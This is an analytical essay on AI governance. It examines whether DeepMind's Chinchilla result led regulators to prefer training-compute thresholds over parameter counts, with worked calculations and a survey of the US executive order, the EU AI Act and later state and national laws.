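If projects that use less than a certain amount of compute can't produce a dangerous model, those projects need no supervision. Compute can provide such an upper bound on capability as long as methods stay the same. Parameter count provides a weaker bound, because a developer can keep improving a model of fixed size by training it on more text, until it approaches the limit for that size.

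Screening is less demanding in that it can pick up harmless models, because a closer look will clear them, but it shouldn't miss the most capable ones. Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter of this kind. They compare it with rules in other fields, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of starting a full ecological risk assessment only when a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. They also argue that cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties.

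Among the models of 2020 to 2022, a limit of 100 billion parameters would have covered GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and MT-NLG but missed Chinchilla, the best of the five. A limit of 4 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute would have covered Chinchilla and MT-NLG, as well as Gopher, a weaker model than Chinchilla, and left out GPT-3 and Jurassic-1.

A screen also has to be hard to avoid. A developer facing a limit on parameters could do what DeepMind did and train a smaller model on more text, which gives a better model for the same compute. The limit would push the developer toward the more capable design. Under a limit on compute, a developer who halves its budget raises the avoidable loss by about 13%, even if it divides the remaining compute optimally between parameters and text. Heim and Koessler rate training compute "high" and parameter count "medium" for difficulty of circumvention. For correlation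 with risk, they rate compute "medium" and parameter count "low to medium". They describe these ratings, which are their own judgments rather than measurements, as a first pass. Both measures get the top rating for ease of measurement, so the case for compute rests on the other criteria.

These findings do not make parameter count or training compute a good guide to harm. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla and used an automatic classifier to compare their toxicity with that of Gopher's output. The mean scores were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference even though the models clearly differ in capability. Gopher's developers had earlier found that adding parameters made almost no difference to toxicity. Toxic language is a narrow kind of harm, however, and a more capable model may still be more dangerous in other ways, such as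 helping someone break into a computer system.

### Converting compute into size

Someone defending parameter count could reply that Chinchilla solved the problem it had exposed. If every developer now trains on 20 tokens per parameter, size and text grow together, and the larger model is also the one with more compute. Under that assumption each measure can be calculated from the other. Replacing D with 20N in the formula for training compute gives

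C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N², so N ≈ √(C/120).

Heim and Koessler similarly argue that training compute makes a separate parameter count unnecessary. If developers use scaling laws to divide their compute between parameters and training data, then for a given model design, training compute implies the number of parameters.

The table gives the size of a compute-optimal model for three amounts of compute. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as its threshold, and the revoked US order used 10²⁶. The last three columns are interpolated between the estimates in the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues.

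| Training compute | 120N² rule | Training curves | Fixed budgets | Fitted formula, as published in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 billion | 28 billion | 27 billion | 19 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 billion | 281 billion | 258 billion | 157 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 913 billion | 887 billion | 797 billion | 452 billion |

The rule agrees closely with the training-curve estimates. For every size that Hoffmann and colleagues list, from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters, it gives a compute figure within 8% of theirs. The small difference arises because their best ratio rises slightly, from about 20 tokens per parameter for small models to 21.6 for the largest. The fixed-budget method gives somewhat smaller models. The fitted formula gives much smaller ones because of the error that researchers found in 2024, so anyone who relied on it before then would have matched 10²⁶ FLOP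 to about half the right size. (The 2022 paper also lists the compute for a 175-billion-parameter model under this formula as 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is evidently a misprint for 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is the figure its token count implies.)

Training compute grows with the square of parameter count, so a model with twice the parameters needs four times the compute. This also magnifies errors when compute is estimated from parameter count, since a count that is 10% too high gives a compute estimate that is 21% too high.

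The conversion from training compute to parameter count depends heavily on the assumed number of training tokens per parameter. A model trained with C FLOP at r tokens per parameter has N = √(C/6r) parameters. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 990 billion parameters at GPT-3's ratio of 1.7, 289 billion at the Chinchilla ratio of 20, and 91 billion at a ratio of 200. A developer who wants the lowest loss with that compute should choose 289 billion. Developers can have good reasons to choose another ratio, however, so a conversion that assumes 20 gives a model's actual size only if its developer used that ratio.

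### Mixture-of-experts models

The conversion also assumes a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model therefore has a total parameter count, which includes every expert, and an active count, which includes only the parameters it uses for one token.

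In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can raise the parameter count by adding experts without adding much arithmetic. Hoffmann and colleagues cite two such models from 2021, Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.7 trillion parameters, and GLaM, with 1.2 trillion. Both had more than twice as many parameters as MT-NLG, but such models take relatively little compute to train and run. For this reason, the usual lists of the largest models, including Hoffmann and colleagues' own, listed dense models separately.

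A recent example is Large 4, which the French company Mistral previewed on October 6, 2026, and released for download on October 29. Mistral (2026) reports that it has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, plus one that all tokens share. If the 128 experts are the same size, these figures imply that together they hold about 1.03 trillion parameters and that the model uses the remaining 20 billion or so for every token.

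Even the active count isn't fully settled. In *Large 4*, an article for the German hardware site Hardwareluxx about the October preview, Gerke put it at about 49 billion. The difference from 52 billion may come from a different way of counting rather than a change in the model, and it is tiny compared with the gap between either figure and the total.

Mistral's model has 52 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 6 × 52 billion operations, or 3.1 × 10¹¹. Using the total parameter count instead would give 6.3 × 10¹², about 20 times too many. The gap is wider under the 120N² rule, which squares the parameter count. The active count gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half of Chinchilla's compute, while the total gives 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold in the revoked US order. Neither figure is an estimate of the compute Mistral used. The rule's ratio of 20 training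 tokens per parameter comes from experiments on dense models, which don't settle which count to use.

Two other Mistral models show that total parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. Small 4, from March 2026, has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token, as The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* reports. Medium 3.5 followed in April, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* (2026) lists it as a dense model with 128 billion, all of which are used for each token. Their totals differ by less than 10%, but Medium 3.5 uses about 21 times as many parameters for each token, so training it on the same text would take about 21 times as much compute.

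The active parameter count is also a poor measure of capability. Hoffmann and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts models as having "a large effective model size" for the compute they use, which is why developers build them. If the extra experts improve a model, its capability falls somewhere between what its active and total counts would suggest for a dense model. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite an early 2022 study which found that the benefit of adding experts shrinks as models grow. They caution that the study may have underestimated the benefit because it trained every model on the same number of tokens, a flaw they had also found in the 2020 scaling law.

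Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the use of compute as a proxy for capability. If experts lower the loss without adding much arithmetic, a mixture-of-experts model can outperform a dense one trained with the same compute, and a bound calculated from dense models is too low. But training compute still has a clear meaning, the number of operations in the training run, while a parameter count means little until someone specifies whether it includes all the parameters or only those active for each token. Both counts are useful, because the total determines how much memory the model needs and the active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

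### Pruning

Developers can also change a model's parameter count after training it. In pruning, a developer removes parameters that contribute little to the model's output, such as weights close to zero, and may then briefly retrain the model to recover lost performance. Heim and Koessler list pruning among the ways to manipulate a parameter count, since it can reduce the count without necessarily reducing a model's capability or risk. They don't estimate how much a developer can remove, and the loss of capability presumably grows with the number of parameters removed.

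Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, using 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then removes half the parameters. Applying the 120N² rule to the remaining 150 billion parameters gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the compute actually used. A legal limit of 200 billion parameters would cover the model before pruning but not after it, even if the two versions performed almost equally well. Pruning does not change the compute used in the original training run.

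The parameter count also depends on how the developer prunes. Deleting the unwanted weights leaves 150 billion numbers in the file, while setting them to zero leaves 300 billion, half of which have no effect. A rule based on size would have to specify whether the zeros count.

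## Did the Chinchilla result lead policy researchers to choose training compute?

The evidence that Chinchilla led policy researchers to choose training compute is weak, though the result did affect some of their calculations. It is a good reason for regulators to prefer compute to parameter count, and the dates fit. DeepMind's paper came out in March 2022, and the best-known proposals for compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies, followed in 2023 and 2024. But if the paper had led to the choice, researchers should have shown little interest in compute before March 2022, and should have cited Hoffmann and colleagues afterwards when explaining why compute was better than parameter count. The record does not fit either expectation well.

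### GPT-2 and release by size

The clearest case of controlling an AI model by its parameter count is OpenAI's release of GPT-2. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then one with 774 million and finally the full model with 1.5 billion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the staged release took nine months.

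Size was a convenient scale because the four models were versions of one design, but OpenAI didn't claim that models became dangerous at a particular number of parameters. It used the delay to look for misuse and work with outside partners. It published the two largest versions after finding little misuse and learning more about the model's benefits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as giving time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

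Staged release continued after GPT-2 but came to mean staged access. The 2021 report recommended that outside auditors examine models during a staged release, and suggested that a neutral board decide who got early access. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the model's parameters later, but they leaked after 12 days. Neither example used compute in place of size. GPT-2's release was one company's decision about one model, which is too little to count as an established practice of governing by size that Chinchilla could have overturned.

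### Compute before March 2022

Policy interest in compute is at least four years older than Chinchilla. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, traces it to Tim Hwang's 2018 paper *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. In the same year, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which analyzed the rapid growth in the computation used for the largest training runs. In 2019, Richard Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit more computation work best in the end. The 2020 scaling laws then allowed researchers to estimate how much a given increase in compute would improve a model.

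*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and others, came out in February 2022, a month before Chinchilla, so its use of compute as a measure of progress did not depend on that result. The team recorded the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems and divided the history into a period before deep learning, a deep learning period and a recent period of very large models. They called compute a "quantifiable proxy" for progress in machine learning, citing Kaplan and colleagues, Sutton and other work on scaling. Their dataset is titled *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*, so they were collecting model sizes as well.

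The idea that governments should monitor AI development also predates the Chinchilla result. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. They argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information, and that companies would exploit this gap to deploy harmful technology. A threshold for reporting large training runs is one way to get such information, but their proposal concerned capabilities and impacts in general.

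Many of the researchers who later wrote about compute had been working on related questions for years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is one of the main works on the subject. Ten of its nineteen authors had contributed to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 report on how AI companies could make claims that outsiders can check. Heim had worked on the February 2022 study of compute trends. Shavit was already citing the 2024 work as forthcoming in March 2023, and described it as identifying what makes compute a uniquely useful lever for governance.

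This history shows that Chinchilla did not draw policy researchers' attention to compute. The result may still have shaped specific later proposals, some of which cite it.

### Counting chips to catch a Chinchilla

Shavit, then at Harvard, named his paper after DeepMind's Chinchilla model. He asked how a government could verify that companies or other governments were obeying rules on large training runs. He used nuclear inspection as a precedent. Inspectors need to know how equipment was used because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or weapons material, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

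His system has three parts. Software built into each data-center chip would, at random moments, save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run, including its data and settings, so that inspectors could match a saved copy to the run that produced it. Governments would also track chips from the few factories that make them, so that no one could secretly stockpile them. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips.

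The amount of compute in a run determines how many chips they have to check. Suppose there are ten million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training Chinchilla in 30 days would occupy about 222 of them. A randomly chosen chip would have about one chance in 47,000 of having taken part and saved a copy during that time. If inspectors check s chips, the probability that they miss the run is

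(1 − 1/47,000)^s.

To get this down to 10%, they need to check about 109,000 chips a month, or 1.33 million a year. A larger run is easier to catch because it uses more chips. Shavit calculated the figures below for the same stock of ten million.

| Model | Training compute | Chips needed to train it in a year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 | 2.43 million |
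| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | 19 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 82 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters, trained by the Chinchilla rule | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters, trained by the Chinchilla rule | 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion parameters, trained by the Chinchilla rule | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 412,000 | 58 |

The Chinchilla result makes a large difference in the last three rows, which use Hoffmann and colleagues' projections. Training a trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, as was usual before 2022, would take only 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same method, inspectors would have to check about 425,000 chips a year to catch that run, 70 times as many as for a model of the same size trained on the recommended amount of text. Inspecting chips therefore looks much more practical if developers keep building larger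 models and follow the Chinchilla rule. For runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, and assuming chips three times as fast, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover the whole world, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Chinchilla also makes inspection harder in one respect, because developers can reach a given capability with a smaller, less conspicuous training run. Shavit made the more general point that as algorithms improve, inspectors would need to check more chips to enforce a rule on models of a given capability.

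Although he used Chinchilla for these projections, he cited older work, by Kaplan and colleagues and by Sutton, to justify compute as a sign of capability. His list of the properties of a training run that inspectors could verify includes total compute, the kind of data, the training settings and test scores, but not parameter count. He comes closest to an argument based on Chinchilla in an appendix, where he says that many recent breakthroughs came from increasing either model size or training data, and that both take more compute. He cites Hoffmann and colleagues there, along with Kaplan and colleagues. This is a reason to prefer a measure that reflects both size and data, but he doesn't say that size alone would mislead.

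Much of his case for compute is about hardware. Training a leading model takes specialized chips, which governments can count, track and inspect. The US government had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly over concerns about weapons and human rights. Inspectors enforcing a limit on parameters would have nothing comparable to track.

### A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP

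*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a specific number. Its contributors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, and included Shavit and Whittlestone. It proposed rules for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some of these rules would apply during development, so regulators would need a definition they could apply before training. The paper suggested basing it on the data, algorithms and compute a developer planned to use.

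One option was to cover any such general model trained with more than some amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ FLOP. They argued that the rule would be simple and objective, and that a developer would know in advance whether it applied. They put the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at nearly $100 million or more, so anyone who exceeded the threshold could probably afford to comply. None of these advantages depends on how developers should divide compute between parameters and text.

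They also needed evidence that compute tracks capability, which they gave in an appendix on scaling laws. The appendix reproduces the 2020 curves from Kaplan and colleagues, with a note that Hoffmann and colleagues had updated them. It lists parameters as an input to training, alongside data and compute. The options for a legal definition don't include a limit on parameters, so the appendices never weigh parameter count against compute.

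Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold but did not definitely recommend it. Because the same number of operations will produce more capable models as algorithms improve, they suggested lowering the threshold over time according to new models' scores on standard tests. They also noted that someone could take a published model from just under the threshold and train it further. As a possible remedy, they suggested minimal requirements on publishing models trained with up to one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold.

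They also considered covering only models expected to outperform those already shown to be safe. This was difficult because a new model might use less compute and a smaller dataset than a safe one and still outperform it, thanks to a better algorithm or better data. Gopher and Chinchilla had shown how much performance can differ between two models with equal compute, but the discussion doesn't mention them.

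The US executive order of October 2023 used the same figure, 10²⁶, about three months after the paper first appeared. The match doesn't prove that officials took the number from the paper. 10²⁶ is a round number, and it was higher than the compute used to train any model then in use. The paper was also revised, and Heim and Koessler cite a version from November 2023, after the order.

### Heim and Koessler's comparison of metrics

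The fullest defense of compute thresholds came in 2024 from Heim and Koessler, who wrote that few earlier papers had suggested them. They gave six reasons for using training compute:

- Compute is a sign of risk, through a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to lower the loss, lower loss tends to improve capabilities, and more capable models can do more harm. People also use capable models more widely, so more is at stake when they fail.
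- It is a single number that is cheap to calculate.
- It is hard to evade without weakening the model, whereas a developer could do badly on a test on purpose.
- Developers know it before deployment and can estimate it before training.
- Outsiders can check it. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or its training data.
- It tracks cost, so a threshold mostly spares small companies and academics. They estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10²⁶ about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about the price of renting chips.

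The cost advantage weakens over time. The computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips reportedly doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed compute threshold covers smaller and smaller companies.

Only the first reason relies directly on scaling laws, and for it Heim and Koessler cite Hoffmann and colleagues alongside Kaplan and colleagues, Sutton and others. Heim and Koessler rated eleven metrics to compare compute with the alternatives. The table shows their "first-pass" ratings for six of these metrics.

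| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training? | Outsiders can verify | Correlation with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
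| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

In the table, parameter count and training compute have the same ratings for ease of measurement, early availability and outside verification. The equal ratings for verification are a little surprising, because a cloud company can estimate compute from its own records but would need information about the model itself to count parameters. If that difference matters, compute has an advantage that is missing from the table and unrelated to Chinchilla.

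Heim and Koessler rate training compute above parameter count for correlation with risk, difficulty of evasion and correlation with cost. Chinchilla could support all three ratings, since it showed how much the amount of training text matters. Yet they explain the weakness of parameter counts mainly by mixture-of-experts designs and pruning. Google's Switch Transformer had already made the problem with mixture-of-experts models clear in 2021. Heim and Koessler cite only Kaplan and colleagues for the claim that parameter count tracks capability at all.

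The rating for correlation with risk also depends on what is held constant. Heim and Koessler say they judged each metric with the other variables fixed. Parameter count is a fair sign of capability if the amount of text is fixed, but not if compute is. They refer to parameters "trained on a given amount of data", which suggests they held the amount of text constant.

### Does compute make parameter count redundant?

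One argument policy researchers make against a separate parameter count is that compute already implies a model's size. This assumes compute-optimal training, but not Chinchilla's particular ratio of training tokens to parameters. The 2020 scaling law also gave a best size for each compute budget. For Gopher's compute, that size was about seven times Chinchilla's, but a regulator could calculate size from compute under either law, as long as developers followed it.

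The Chinchilla rule gives compute from parameter count as well as parameter count from compute, so compute has the advantage only if developers depart from the rule. But the argument relies on the rule, so it fails if they do. The case for compute therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as how hard a compute threshold is to evade. At most, the argument shows that a second threshold based on parameters would add little.

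Chinchilla arguably points toward a different metric, effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in method. The adjustment is based on how much more compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without those improvements. Gopher and Chinchilla have equal training compute, but Chinchilla has more effective compute because its developers divided the budget better. Heim and Koessler judge that effective compute correlates better with risk than training compute does, but they advise regulators to use training compute instead for now because it is more practical. There is no agreed measure of performance to base effective compute on, it can be calculated only once a model is finished, and verifying it may require access to a company's secrets.

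### An initial filter

Heim and Koessler's choice makes sense because they give compute thresholds a limited role. They describe five decisions a policymaker has to make: which risks to address, which models could pose them, which metric to use to identify those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require of models above it. They would first use a metric that is easy to measure because it makes clear who is covered, although a metric closer to risk would make the requirements better targeted.

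In their scheme, the government gets information about any model that crosses the compute threshold, and the company must study the model's risks. The company may also have to take precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, which it can drop if the model turns out to be safe. Capability tests then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs. Models below the threshold avoid this scrutiny, but general rules, such as those on copyright, privacy and discrimination, would still apply.

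The right compute threshold depends on how cautious the regulator wants to be. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the training compute of the most advanced models at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold above that range would cover only future models with unfamiliar capabilities and might miss existing risky ones. A threshold below it would leave a margin of safety but would also burden companies whose models later proved harmless.

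Other researchers give compute the same role. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk" but note that it is easy to measure and forecast early. They would use compute to select models for scrutiny, capability thresholds to trigger safety measures, and risk estimates to help set those thresholds. In February 2025, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, described compute as the common initial metric for identifying models that need oversight. They pointed to the US order and the EU AI Act, so their remark is evidence that governments had widely adopted compute, but not new evidence that it works.

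### How much does Chinchilla explain?

Most of the case for compute doesn't depend on Chinchilla, and Anderljung and colleagues could have made nearly the same proposal if Hoffmann and colleagues had never published. Researchers already had evidence from the 2020 scaling laws that compute improves models, and from the mixture-of-experts models of 2021 that parameter counts can mislead. Compute can also be measured early, verified by outsiders, linked to cost and controlled through chips, whatever the ratio of tokens to parameters.

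The documented contributions of the Chinchilla paper fall short of leading policy researchers to choose training compute. Shavit's projections of future training runs drew on it, and it updated the scaling laws that later authors cited. It also strengthened the case for preferring compute to parameter count, although Heim and Koessler gave different reasons for that preference.

Chinchilla may still have influenced papers that don't cite it. By 2023, people working on large models knew the result well, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that trained such models. They may have left parameter count off their list of options because they thought Chinchilla had settled the matter, or equally because compute had been the usual measure in their field since 2018. The published texts would look the same in both cases, so evidence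 of influence would have to come from drafts, correspondence or the contributors' recollections.

The order of events is just as inconclusive. Proposals for numerical thresholds followed Chinchilla, but they also followed the US chip restrictions of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT a month later, either of which could have encouraged governments to act. Heim and Koessler compared compute with parameter count directly, and their comparison can justify the US and EU choices. But it cannot have caused them, because it was published in 2024, after the US order had set its threshold and EU lawmakers had agreed on theirs.

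## Where do laws still count parameters, and how were the counts turned into FLOP?

Legislators kept using parameter counts in legal texts for two years after the Chinchilla paper, but mostly to describe the kind of model a text was about. For thresholds that triggered a duty, they usually chose training compute, measured in operations (FLOP). The two measures can select quite different models, and European Union officials eventually had to convert parameter counts into FLOP.

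### Two measures in one US order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, nineteen months after the Chinchilla paper. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, works in a wide range of contexts, performs well at tasks that could cause serious harm (such as helping someone design a biological weapon) or could easily be modified to do so, and has "at least tens of billions of parameters".

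The reporting duty counted operations instead. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". That wording includes whole-number arithmetic, so a developer could not avoid the duty by switching number formats. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters.

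In practice, the order's compute threshold decided which developers of general models had to report, because its parameter minimum corresponds to far less compute. If "tens of billions" means at least 20 billion parameters, a compute-optimal model of the minimum size takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, about one two-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The minimum could only have exempted a model from reporting if its developer had used 10²⁶ FLOP to train fewer than 20 billion parameters, which would take more than 800 trillion tokens.

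The parameter count did affect a study that the order requested from the Commerce Department, on models whose parameters anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. The NTIA conceded that a model's parameter count may not match its performance, and that the report excluded capable models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Smaller models need less memory, so people can run them more easily on their own computers, and the study of the risks of open publication therefore left out the models likely to spread furthest.

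In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule, again at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

### Three places in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

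The Act uses a parameter count at its lower tier, which covers general-purpose models. The legal definition of these models, in Article 3(63), contains no number, but recital 98 does. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation but create no duties. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 98*, the text treats models "with at least a billion of parameters" as general if developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervision, a model learns from data that nobody has labelled, for example by predicting the next word of a text.

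Recital 98 therefore combines size with data, which is sensible in light of the Chinchilla result, but it gives a number only for size. A company with a two-billion-parameter model could not tell from the recital whether it had used a "large amount" of data.

For the upper tier, Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below the threshold. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which lists the number of parameters first, then the quality or size of the data set, then training compute, followed by criteria such as the kinds of input and output the model handles.

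Annex XIII sets no minimum for parameters, so a large parameter count can support a designation but cannot trigger one automatically. The annex also lets the Commission assess compute from other evidence, including the estimated cost, time or energy of training, which helps when a developer has not published its token count.

### Other bills and laws

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a US bill of December 2023, adopted much of the executive order's definition but lowered the parameter count, so that a foundation model "generally" has at least a billion parameters. The word "generally" makes this figure more a description than a limit. The bill would have covered companies whose models had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. It would have required them to disclose information about the computing power used for training, but it set no compute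 threshold. Congress did not pass it.

In China, a group of legal scholars published a proposal for a national AI law in March 2024. It would impose stricter duties on "critical" AI, a category that includes foundation models that reach a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use. The scholars gave no number for compute or parameters. The proposal has no legal force.

The later laws don't count parameters. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later refinement. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same compute threshold and added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier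 model at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be.

| Text | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | At least tens of billions, in the definition | More than 10²⁶ for reporting; 10²³ for biological data |
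| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (2023 bill) | Generally at least a billion, in the definition | Disclosure only |
| EU AI Act (2024) | At least a billion in recital 98; a criterion in Annex XIII | More than 10²⁵ in Article 51; a criterion in Annex XIII |
| Chinese scholars' draft (2024) | Unspecified level | Unspecified level |
| California SB 53 (2025) | None | More than 10²⁶ |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | None | More than 10²⁶ |
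| South Korean decree (2026) | None | 10²⁶ |

All three texts that put a number on parameters took shape in the last months of 2023, when EU negotiators were also settling the main terms of the AI Act. In each, the number only helps to define a type of model, although the EU's Annex XIII also lists parameters, without a number, among the criteria for systemic risk. The later laws define the type in words instead. SB 53, for example, describes a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The compute thresholds in the California, New York and Korean laws are the same as the US order's reporting threshold, and legislators could have copied that number without any view on scaling laws, so the move away from parameter counts doesn't show that they had learned from Chinchilla.

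### Why the Commission replaced the billion

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. In April 2025 the European Commission (2025) opened a consultation on guidelines for deciding which models were general-purpose and for estimating training compute. The consultation paper proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, the Commission treated this threshold as a proxy for generality and capability, and a model that exceeded it and could generate text or images would have been presumed general-purpose unless its provider rebutted the presumption.

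The European Commission published the final version of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025. Under these guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the threshold rose tenfold after the consultation.

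The Commission did not simply apply the billion-parameter figure. It says it could not list every capability that makes a model general, and it wanted a test that many small companies could apply cheaply. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure, typically proportional to their product, so one threshold can replace two. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says its approach may change, and that it may one day use benchmarks instead.

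This is the closest any of the legal texts comes to Chinchilla's implication that size alone is an inadequate measure. But the Commission does not mention Chinchilla when it gives this reason. It cites Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper for the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. Chinchilla overturned that paper's advice on how to divide compute between size and data, but the formula only counts operations and holds under either scaling law, so the citation is sound. Still, the guidelines offer no evidence that the Chinchilla result persuaded the Commission. The recital already referred to both size and data, and anyone trying to combine them into a single number would have ended up multiplying them.

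The rule also allows exceptions. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission gives examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that would still fall outside the rules. One only transcribes speech, and others fill in damaged parts of images, play chess or model the weather. The chess and weather models also don't generate language, images or video, so the output requirement would exclude them regardless of their training compute.

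The FLOP threshold rose tenfold between April and July, while the recital's figure of a billion parameters stayed the same, because the Commission changed its reference models. It bases the threshold on the compute developers typically use to train models of about a billion parameters, and its earlier list included several that took less than 10²³ FLOP. In a footnote to the final guidelines, it says that academic groups and non-profit organizations had trained those models purely for research, so it dropped them as unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. That is a reasonable choice, but it shows how much the threshold depends on the sample.

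The change affected small developers. When the final figure was published, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. A threshold of 10²² would have raised both numbers. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission enforces these duties and says it will follow its own interpretation.

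A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. Here too the Commission counts operations, regardless of how many parameters the company changed.

### The eight reference models

An annex to the guidelines describes the eight models that the Commission used to justify 10²³. It does not name them or their developers, but it gives enough detail to repeat the calculations. The table lists them from smallest to largest, and the tokens-per-parameter column is calculated from the two columns before it.

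| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
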